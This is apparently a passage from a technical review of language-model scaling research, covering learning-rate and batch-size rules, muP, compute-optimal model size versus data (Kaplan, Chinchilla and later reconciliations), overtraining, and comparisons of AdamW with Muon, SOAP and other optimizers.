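Recent measurements on language models come close to the square-root rule but don't settle the matter. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.558 for a model of 208 million parameters and batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With that exponent, an eightfold larger batch needs a learning rate 3.2 times higher, compared with 2.8 times under the square-root rule and 8 times under the linear rule. The experiments used MuonH rather than Adam. MuonH is a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix. MuonH also holds every weight matrix at a fixed overall size, so it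 needs no weight decay.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tried 216 combinations of hyperparameter scaling rules on a language model trained with Muon and AdamW. The best combination kept the learning rates fixed and multiplied the weight decay by k. Once the batch reached 1 million tokens, the linear and square-root rules derived from theory did worse than changing nothing. For an image classifier, the best combination was square-root scaling of the learning rates with no change to the weight decay. Even within language modelling, square-root scaling was best for batches up to 512,000 tokens, and a fixed learning rate was best for larger ones.

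An unchanged learning rate and one that grows with an exponent of 0.558 may produce similar changes in the size of each update relative to the weights. If training runs long enough for weight decay to balance the growth that the updates cause, this relative size settles at a value proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay. Multiplying the decay by k and leaving the learning rate alone therefore raises the relative update by a factor of √k. In MuonH, the learning rate sets the relative update directly, and its best value grew roughly as √k. The AdamW rule multiplies both the learning rate and the decay by √k, so it also raises the relative update by √k. It is uncertain whether runs of 1.7 billion tokens were long enough for the balance to form.

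Dang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any single exponent could be right. In a simplified model of training, the best exponent moves from one half towards one as the curvature in a direction increases relative to its noise, and this ratio varies widely across the directions in a real network. To test this, they switched a language-model run from batches of 128,000 tokens to 2 million, scaling the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions. For most of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the increase in loss caused by the switch, whereas doing the same for 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The effect vanished near the end, once the learning rate had decayed. They also found that the best optimizer changes with batch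 size, even when each optimizer is retuned at every size.

### Wider models

A rule for batch size doesn't help when the network grows. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Metz trained plain networks with three hidden layers on ImageNet, and used widths of 64, 128 and 256 to choose a learning rate of 0.0003 for Adam. He then trained eight networks at that rate, with widths spanning more than two orders of magnitude. Their losses lay on a nearly straight line. When he extended the line by a little over one more order of magnitude and trained a network of that width, its loss was far worse than the line predicted.

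To find out why, Metz trained networks of 12 widths at 12 learning rates, with three random starting points for each combination, or 432 runs. The best learning rate fell steadily as the width grew, roughly as a power law. With a smaller rate, the wide network's loss came close to the original prediction. So the trend in the best achievable loss had held, but the unstated assumption that 0.0003 would suit every width was wrong. Metz points out that some other setting could cause the same problem at the next order of magnitude, and that nobody would know without running the experiment at that scale.

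Xiao found the same fault in language models. Xiao trained six-layer models with widths from 128 to 6,144, all for 200,000 steps at a learning rate of 2/1024. Loss improved smoothly with width until 3,072, where the trend broke. That model's loss had spiked early in training before recovering. Xiao then added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that an attention layer compares so that the comparison can't produce extreme values. This removed the spikes and made the scaling curve smooth again, which hid the fault.

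Xiao compared the constant rate with one of 2/D, where D is the width. Up to a width of 1,024 the two performed almost equally, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead. Beyond that, 2/D was better, and its lead grew with width, with or without QK-Norm. In models without QK-Norm, it also reduced the instability. The constant rate had been too high for the wide models (six times the 2/D value at the largest width), and QK-Norm had removed the instability but not the loss of efficiency. Most teams would have stopped once the curve was smooth, because they would have had no reason to look for a better rate.

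### Maximal update parametrization

The factor 1/D follows from a short argument, which *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends to many optimizers. A unit in a hidden layer adds up D inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and their sum grows only as √D. Starting weights of size 1/√D therefore keep the output the same size as D grows.

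In an update, however, the terms don't cancel. The gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the changes line up with the inputs and their effects add up. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If each weight moves by 0.001 and the inputs have size 1, the output shifts by about 1 when there are 1,000 inputs and by about 4 when there are 4,000. To keep the shift constant, the learning rate has to fall as 1/D.

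Maximal update parametrization (muP), which Greg Yang and colleagues developed, applies this reasoning to every layer. It sets the starting weights and learning rates so that each layer's output changes as much as possible at every step without the change growing as the model gets wider. A researcher can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use muP to convert it for a wide one.

The theory describes the limit of infinite width, and real networks can be far from it. Qiu and colleagues found that with some newer optimizers, the best learning rate under muP still drifted at practical widths, though less than without muP. The rate also needs a correction for depth. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the best rate for MuonH fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24, contradicting the claim by the optimizer's inventors that its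 rate carries over between depths. Dividing the rate by the square root of the depth, together with a matching change to the layers' outputs, kept the best value between 0.014 and 0.016.

The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the measured best rate was proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32, so training on ten times more text roughly halves it. An earlier team had found the same exponent for AdamW, but no theory yet explains it. At 6 × 10^21 FLOP, MuonH with corrections for depth and training length was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as standard Muon, but only 0.70 times as efficient without them. The uncorrected version had briefly kept pace at intermediate scales, so a medium-sized trial would not have revealed the problem.

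### Weight decay in longer runs

The derivation of muP holds the number of training steps fixed as width grows, and muP's standard advice to use the same weight decay at every width depends on that condition. But doubling a model's width without adding layers roughly quadruples its parameters. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the wider model therefore trains for about four times as many steps at a fixed batch size.

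Xiao compared two recipes under this rule. One used muP and a weight decay, tuned on a model of width 512, that shrank every weight by 0.0566% per step at all widths. The other used a learning rate of 2/D and a decay that also fell as 1/D. The muP recipe did better on small models and worse on large ones. Its weights were also much smaller throughout training.

The decay per step determines how long an update lasts. At 0.0566%, about two thirds of an update's effect is gone after 1,770 steps. That is about a third of a 5,000-step run but less than 1% of a 200,000-step run, so in a long run the decay keeps erasing most of what the model has learned, and the model has to learn it again. Xiao's recipes also differed in learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decay, but the measured size of the weights supports this explanation.

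Qiu and colleagues later found that scaling the decay as 1/D is nearly optimal for several optimizers when training length grows with model size. If the only aim were to make each update last for a fixed share of the run, the decay would have to fall as 1/D², because the number of steps grows as D². The mismatch in training length therefore explains why constant decay fails, but it is not enough alone to determine the right replacement.

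### The largest stable rate and the smallest batch

Two older rules, which need no conversion formula, are to use nearly the largest learning rate at which training remains stable and to prefer small batches. In theory, both help because noisy steps move a model towards solutions that also work on new data. Xiao reproduced each rule on images before testing it on language models.

On CIFAR-10, networks reached zero training error with both a large and a small learning rate, but the large one gave a lower test error. The best rate was close to the largest stable one on CIFAR-10 but far below it for language models. The language-model result held when Xiao changed the optimizer, batch size or model size, or removed QK-Norm, weight decay or the learning-rate schedule. Training language models at the largest stable rate looked smooth but ended with a higher loss than training at the best rate.

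The result depends on what "stable" means. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/h. In real networks, the curvature tends to rise during training until the learning rate is at this limit, yet the loss keeps falling. This is called the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, adapted the idea to AdamW and random batches, and found that language models of up to 787 million parameters spend much of their training there. In one example, raising the learning rate by 20% made training diverge on the bowl-shaped approximation but not on the real loss. The condition disappeared when the learning rate or the batch was small enough. So a language model can train at the edge of stability in this local sense with a learning rate far below the one at which training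 would break down. Xiao's finding concerns the rate at which training breaks down, which is the limit people approach when they follow the old rule of thumb.

For batch size, Xiao first trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Smaller batches gave lower test error but higher training error, as one would expect if their noise reduces overfitting. On the same dataset, Goyal and colleagues had found that large batches without warmup raised both training and test error. Warmup nearly eliminated this disadvantage, so they attributed it to optimization. The two results suggest that small batches can do better on ImageNet either because they reduce overfitting or because large batches make optimization harder, depending on the rest of the training setup.

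Xiao trained language models of 19 million and 151 million parameters with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences, trying 11 learning rates for each batch size. Intermediate batch sizes gave the lowest loss, and both very small and very large batches did worse. Overfitting can't be the reason, because the models saw each text only once, and Xiao leaves the cause open. The noise scale explains why very large batches did worse, since every run had the same amount of text and larger batches therefore took fewer steps. But small batches should use text most efficiently when the learning rate is right, so the noise scale doesn't explain why they also did worse.

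Adam's settings may partly explain why small batches seemed to do harm. Xiao's default configuration averages squared gradients over roughly the last 20 steps, which covers about 20,000 sequences at the largest batch size but only about 320 at the smallest. The best rule Dang and colleagues found for language models adjusts this average so that it always covers the same amount of text. If Xiao kept the default at every batch size, some of the apparent harm came from a setting that suited larger batches.

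## Dividing compute between model size and data

A team with a good learning rate and batch size still has to decide how large to make its model and how much text to train it on. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed compute budget C, doubling the size of the model therefore halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

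Kaplan and colleagues gave the first widely used rule in 2020. From models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimated that the best model size and amount of text grow as

$$N \propto C^{0.73} \qquad\qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With a thousand times more compute, a team following this rule would train a model 155 times larger on only 6.5 times more text. The team would also stop training long before the loss levelled off, because a large model stopped early reached a lower loss than a small model trained to convergence with the same compute.

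Developers moved in that direction. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion. Both trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 and 1.1 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on half a token per parameter. None of the three went as far as the rule recommended. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens.

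Kaplan and colleagues knew that the rule had to fail somewhere. It adds text so slowly as compute grows that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss achievable with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down at or before that point. That was orders of magnitude more compute than they had used in their experiments, but Gopher's training budget later came within a factor of two of it.

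### Equal growth

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split again, using larger models and three methods. In one, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, using four training lengths for each, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each budget, and found the size with the lowest loss. These two methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49, which means parameters and text should grow at the same rate.

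The remaining method used the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Substituting D = C/6N gives

$$N \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)} \qquad\qquad D \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

so N and D both grow as √C if a and b are equal. The original fit gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size, and a best size for Gopher's budget of only 40 billion parameters, with 60 tokens for each. Hoffmann and colleagues put the lower figure down to curvature at high compute. But the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted give an exponent of 0.51, and 72 billion parameters with 18 tokens each, so most of the disagreement between the methods came from the faulty fit.

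The first method gives a nearly constant ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, from 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters to 21.2 trillion for one with 1 trillion. If D = 20N, compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A budget of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP therefore pays for

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{5.8 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 70 \text{ billion parameters}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.4 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

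DeepMind trained this model, called Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Chinchilla used a better optimizer, AdamW instead of Adam, which may explain part of the gain. Hoffmann and colleagues also had no runs at intermediate scales, and they saw signs that the best model size grows even more slowly at high compute. Still, the correction toward smaller models and more data has held up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2023 it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

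### Why the first rule favoured large models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two results to the learning-rate schedule. In every run, Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the rate gradually over about 130 billion tokens, even when they measured the loss much earlier. After the same number of tokens, a run whose rate is still high has a higher loss than one whose rate has come down, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

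Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result on two collections of web text, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one choice after another. The exponent for model size fell as follows:

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
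|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run closed little of the gap, and the last row agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule without any decay. Their rule was right, but their explanation of the earlier error was mostly wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation, attributing the error to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the early part of unfinished runs.

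The largest correction was to count the output layer, which converts a model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This accounted for between 38% and 48% of the drop. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the output layer and the embeddings (the table that turns incoming tokens into vectors) from both model size and compute. They therefore missed about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest.

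Suppose compute grows 10,000-fold across an experiment and the best model size grows 100-fold, so the true exponent is 0.5. If the researcher undercounts both quantities tenfold at the small end but counts them correctly at the large end, compute appears to grow 100,000-fold and model size 1,000-fold. This raises the measured exponent to 3/5, or 0.6.

Another 28% to 31% of the drop came from the length of the warmup. Every run in the 2020 setup warmed up for about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so it would finish training before its learning rate had risen far. The best small models were therefore the ones trained long enough to get through the warmup. This inflated the best amount of text for small budgets, so that amount appeared to grow more slowly with compute, and the best model size appeared to grow faster.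 Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

Tuning accounts for the remaining 25% to 31%. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose a smaller batch and a suitable learning rate for each model size. Small batches did badly until the team also made AdamW average its squared gradients over more steps. This supports the suspicion that the default setting hurt Xiao's small batches. Even with the longer averaging, batches below a certain size did worse.

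Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch-size problem, and their published exponent of 0.73 already included an estimated adjustment for it. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned their own runs but restored the long warmup and the incomplete count, they got 0.717.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained the same gap mostly by algebra. For models of typical proportions, they related the total number of parameters to the number without embeddings by

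$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

Embeddings are half of the total when N is 10 million, but under 5% when N is 1 billion. Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' law was true, rewrote it to exclude embeddings, and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used for the law. They then trained five real models of up to 4.6 million parameters and measured an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

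On this account, how researchers count parameters explains the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.50, and the warmup explains none of it. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88 and used real runs at about a thousand times the compute, so their breakdown is better supported, although the share they attribute to each factor depends on the order in which they corrected the factors. Lourie and colleagues have since found that tuning matters more than parameter counting.

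All three faults shrink with scale. The output layer becomes a small part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and poor settings harm large models less. The exponent of 0.73 partly measured how quickly these small-scale effects fade, so it was bound to be wrong at scales where they had disappeared.

This problem was not visible in the loss curve. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, poor warmup and tuning made the small models' losses too high, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute almost matched the fully corrected one. A researcher could have predicted the next model's loss quite well while choosing the wrong size for it.

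### How much a different ratio costs

Twenty is a rounded figure. In Porian and colleagues' tuned runs, the best ratio was between 14 and 16 on one dataset and between 11 and 22 on the other. The exact value matters little, because the loss is flat near its minimum. The refitted scaling law gives these predictions for Gopher's budget:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Compute needed to match the loss at 20 |
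|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 billion | 310 billion | 1.996 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 139 billion | 693 billion | 1.979 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1 |
| 100 | 31 billion | 3.1 trillion | 1.982 | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 | 9.8 billion | 9.8 trillion | 2.016 | 3.8 times |

A team can therefore match the loss of the 69-billion-parameter model by training a 35-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens per parameter, which takes about 29% more training compute. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so the smaller model uses 6.8 × 10^10 fewer operations on every token its users send or receive. After about 2.4 trillion tokens, this saving equals the extra compute used in training.

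Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a general method. Instead of minimizing loss for a fixed training budget, they fix the loss and minimize

$$6\,N D_{\text{train}} + 2\,N D_{\text{served}}$$

where D_served is the number of tokens the model will process in use. For a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer cuts total compute by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28%. With little use, the answer returns to about 20 tokens per parameter. The developer has to forecast demand before training starts, and the savings rest on the original constants, not the refitted ones.

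They also assume that the scaling law holds at such ratios. Most of the runs behind it had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which they tried only on a model with 150 million parameters. But the loss fell more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the 3.8 in the last row of the table is probably too low.

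Developers have gone far in this direction. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. People call such models overtrained because they use more tokens per parameter than would minimize loss for the same training compute, but they don't overfit as long as the text isn't repeated.

### Overtrained models and fine-tuning

Overtraining may harm a model in a way that appears only after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at many points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the copies kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the copy from 2.3 trillion,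 and its overall performance was about the same as that of a copy from 1.5 trillion.

The learning rate had been falling throughout that run, so the copies differed in more than the amount of text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero by the end of each run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the trained parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, and eventually the extra damage exceeded the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

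They derive the effect in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But if every parameter then receives noise of variance γ², the new feature also carries some of that noise into the output, which raises the error by 2dγ²σ in a network of width d. The net change is

$$\sigma\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)$$

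Strong features are worth learning despite the noise. Once training reaches features weaker than 2dγ², learning each one leaves the network worse after the noise than if it had not learned that feature.

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each small model, longer pretraining eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of general text for four of six fine-tuning tasks. For two, it worsened performance on the task itself.

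The evidence for large models is much weaker. The same tests showed no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio sets the threshold, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens, but that is a guess based on a single model. A developer who plans to fine-tune can check for the problem by fine-tuning copies of the model saved at different points in training, instead of assuming that the last one is best.

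### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, it isn't clear which parameters to count in the ratio of tokens to parameters, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, uses 10 billion of them for any one token, and trains on 2 trillion tokens. It has 20 tokens per parameter by the total count and 200 by the active count. Its training compute, about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, depends on the active count, but all 100 billion parameters store what the model learns and take up memory.

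Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio of training tokens to parameters from dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so it doesn't settle whether to count all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model or only those used on each token. They cite an earlier study in which adding experts helped less as models grew, but they suspect that it underestimated the benefit of experts because it trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

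## Choosing optimizers and architectures from small experiments

After choosing a model size and an amount of training text, a team still has to choose an optimizer and an architecture, and researchers keep proposing new ones. The usual rule of thumb is to try ideas on small models and scale up the winner, which works as long as methods keep their ranking as models grow. The ranking can change because two methods' losses fall at different rates, as with the hypothetical methods A and B. It can also appear to change because researchers tuned one of them poorly at one scale, and it has been hard to tell the two cases apart.

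The longest dispute has been over optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten that, according to their inventors, train language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Few developers of large models have switched from AdamW. The main exception the paper names is the developers of Kimi K2, who used a variant of Muon.

### AdamW and the matrix-based optimizers

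AdamW averages and rescales each weight's gradient separately, even though most of a network's weights belong to matrices that convert the vector from one layer into a vector for the next. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo use this matrix structure to compute their updates.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose its gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

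Multiplying by this matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. On its first step, AdamW has no earlier gradients to average, so it divides each entry by its own size. Muon keeps both directions but sets both factors to 1. Apart from the learning rate and a minus sign, the updates are

$$\text{AdamW: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{Muon: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

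AdamW's update stretches (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the layer learns nothing in the weaker direction. Muon's update moves the layer equally in both. Any gradient matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the stretch in each. Muon averages recent gradients, factors the result and uses UVᵀ as its update.

Shampoo, which is older, keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and updates the weights by

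$$L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

If the averages cover only the current step, this equals UVᵀ. *Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai et al., 2026) therefore describes Shampoo as Muon with a correction for the gradient history. Adam relates in the same way to Signum, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. SOAP uses L and R to find axes along which the gradient's rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated. It rotates the gradient onto those axes, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.

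All this takes extra arithmetic. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that a good implementation keeps the overhead below 10% of each step, so they compare optimizers by how much text each needs to reach a given loss.

### Speedups over a weak baseline

A similar dispute had already arisen over LARS and LAMB, two optimizers that rescale each layer's update and became popular for very large batches. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, point out that nobody had published an attempt to match the best LARS results with a standard optimizer. They matched those results with Nesterov momentum, a method from 1983. Over 50 runs of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of 32,768 images, both optimizers reached a median accuracy of 75.97% in the same number of steps. LAMB's inventors had claimed that Adam could not match LAMB beyond batches of 16,384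 when training BERT, an early language model, but Nado and colleagues got better results with Adam than with LAMB at the largest batch sizes.

Even the shape of the learning rate warmup could decide which optimizer did better. With a linear warmup, LARS led Nesterov momentum by 75.97% to 75.79%. With a quadratic warmup, Nesterov momentum led by 75.92% to 75.69%. If a researcher had used the same schedule for both optimizers, the choice of schedule would have determined the result, even though the comparison would have seemed fair.

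In September 2025, Wen and colleagues reported the same weakness in comparisons for language models. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Tuning that rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Most of the claimed speedups over AdamW were also twofold, so an optimizer could have shown such a speedup without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. When they tuned AdamW on a model of 130 million parameters, the best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times the copied value.

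They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, at 130, 300 and 520 million parameters. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change lowered it by that much. They trained on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, or 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Similar optimizers needed quite different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer that uses signs. After this tuning, the matrix-based optimizers were still ahead, but none had a speedup above 1.4, meaning that AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as much text to reach the same loss.

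### Whether the advantage shrinks with scale

At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of Muon and SOAP over AdamW fell to a factor of about 1.1. With 160 tokens per parameter, AdamW scored slightly higher than Muon on average across ten benchmarks (67.15 against 66.98). Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their AdamW and Muon runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. If that is right, choosing Muon for a model of that size because it did better in small experiments would be a mistake.

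For the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, however, they took the settings from a formula fitted to the best values at the smaller sizes instead of tuning them directly. They checked the formula with a full search at the larger size only for AdamW, where the formula's settings raised the loss by just 0.003. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, some of the decline came from the settings.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different ranking after training about 2,900 models. AdEMAMix and MARS clearly led on their largest dense models, which had 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS corrects the gradient to reduce its noise. SOAP beat AdamW in runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones. Wen and colleagues had instead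 found that SOAP's advantage grew as the amount of text increased.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and methods that reduce noise help most. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Dang and colleagues' finding that the best optimizer changes with batch size, even after retuning, makes this explanation plausible. But Semenov and colleagues used batches of 1 million tokens for their 720-million-parameter models, so batch size can't be the whole explanation. They trained those models with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, while Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best for a 520-million-parameter model. Semenov and colleagues also tuned on runs near 20 tokens per parameter and mostly kept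 those settings for longer runs, which may have hurt SOAP more than AdamW.

The original version of Muon applies no weight decay to the weight matrices. In their experiments, adding it greatly improved Muon at all three sizes tested, so two teams could both report results for "Muon" while using optimizers of very different quality.

Qiu and colleagues tested the claim that the advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow, using the same model widths and depths as Wen and colleagues. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used muP to scale the learning rate for larger models and reduced weight decay in proportion to 1/width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

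They also tried scaling Muon's learning rate and decay as 1/width, which suits AdamW. This brought Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters below 1.1, because Muon's learning rate for square layers should stay the same as width grows, whereas AdamW's has to fall. Muon's update stretches every direction by 1, so it changes the typical entry of such a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. When width grows from 512 to 1,536, AdamW's rule cuts Muon's learning rate to a third of what it should be.

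Weight decay may explain the decline that Wen and colleagues found, though nobody has yet shown that it does. In most implementations, the fraction by which decay shrinks each weight per step is the learning rate multiplied by a fixed coefficient. AdamW's learning rate falls as width grows, so its decay falls too, roughly as it should. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall with width, so neither does its decay, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a fixed coefficient can be far from the best choice. Wen and colleagues had concluded from their smaller models that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning with scale.

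### How little loss separates the two accounts

Small errors in settings can have such large effects because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues use an exponent of 0.05, at the low end of published estimates. If L is proportional to C to the power −0.05, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{0.05}\cdot\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

so 2% of the loss is worth about 40% of the compute (49% without the approximation). The refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, which subtracts a floor from the loss, also gives about 40% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens.

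By the same arithmetic, the difference between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 1.4 is only 1.2% of the loss, or 0.03 nats for a model with a loss of 2.5. A gap that small can be detected only with careful tuning. Wen and colleagues treated settings as equally good if their losses were within 0.0064 of the best, a difference equivalent to roughly 4% of compute. In one of their tests, doubling SOAP's learning rate erased its lead over MARS.

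Eschenhagen and colleagues independently compared Muon with AdamW on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Muon reached a perplexity of 15.11 and AdamW 15.96. Muon's loss was therefore about 2% lower, an advantage similar to the one Qiu and colleagues found. AdamW may have been at a disadvantage, since it had done better with a smaller batch on their 320-million-parameter model and they tested only one batch size on the larger model. They also kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout. The gaps between optimizers narrowed as models grew, but the ranking stayed mostly the same.

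The ranking among matrix-based optimizers was less reliable. Shampoo adds a tiny constant, 10⁻¹² by default, to L and R before inverting them. With the default, one version of Shampoo had a perplexity of 26.13, worse than Muon's 25.68. Tuning the constant, which few researchers would think to do because it is so small, lowered that version's perplexity to 25.36, better than Muon's.

### Results at larger scale

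*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers at NVIDIA on much larger models, including a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion, of which 8 billion are active for each token. Training ran for 1 to 3 trillion tokens. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW at the same batch size. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower loss even with batches twice as large as AdamW's.

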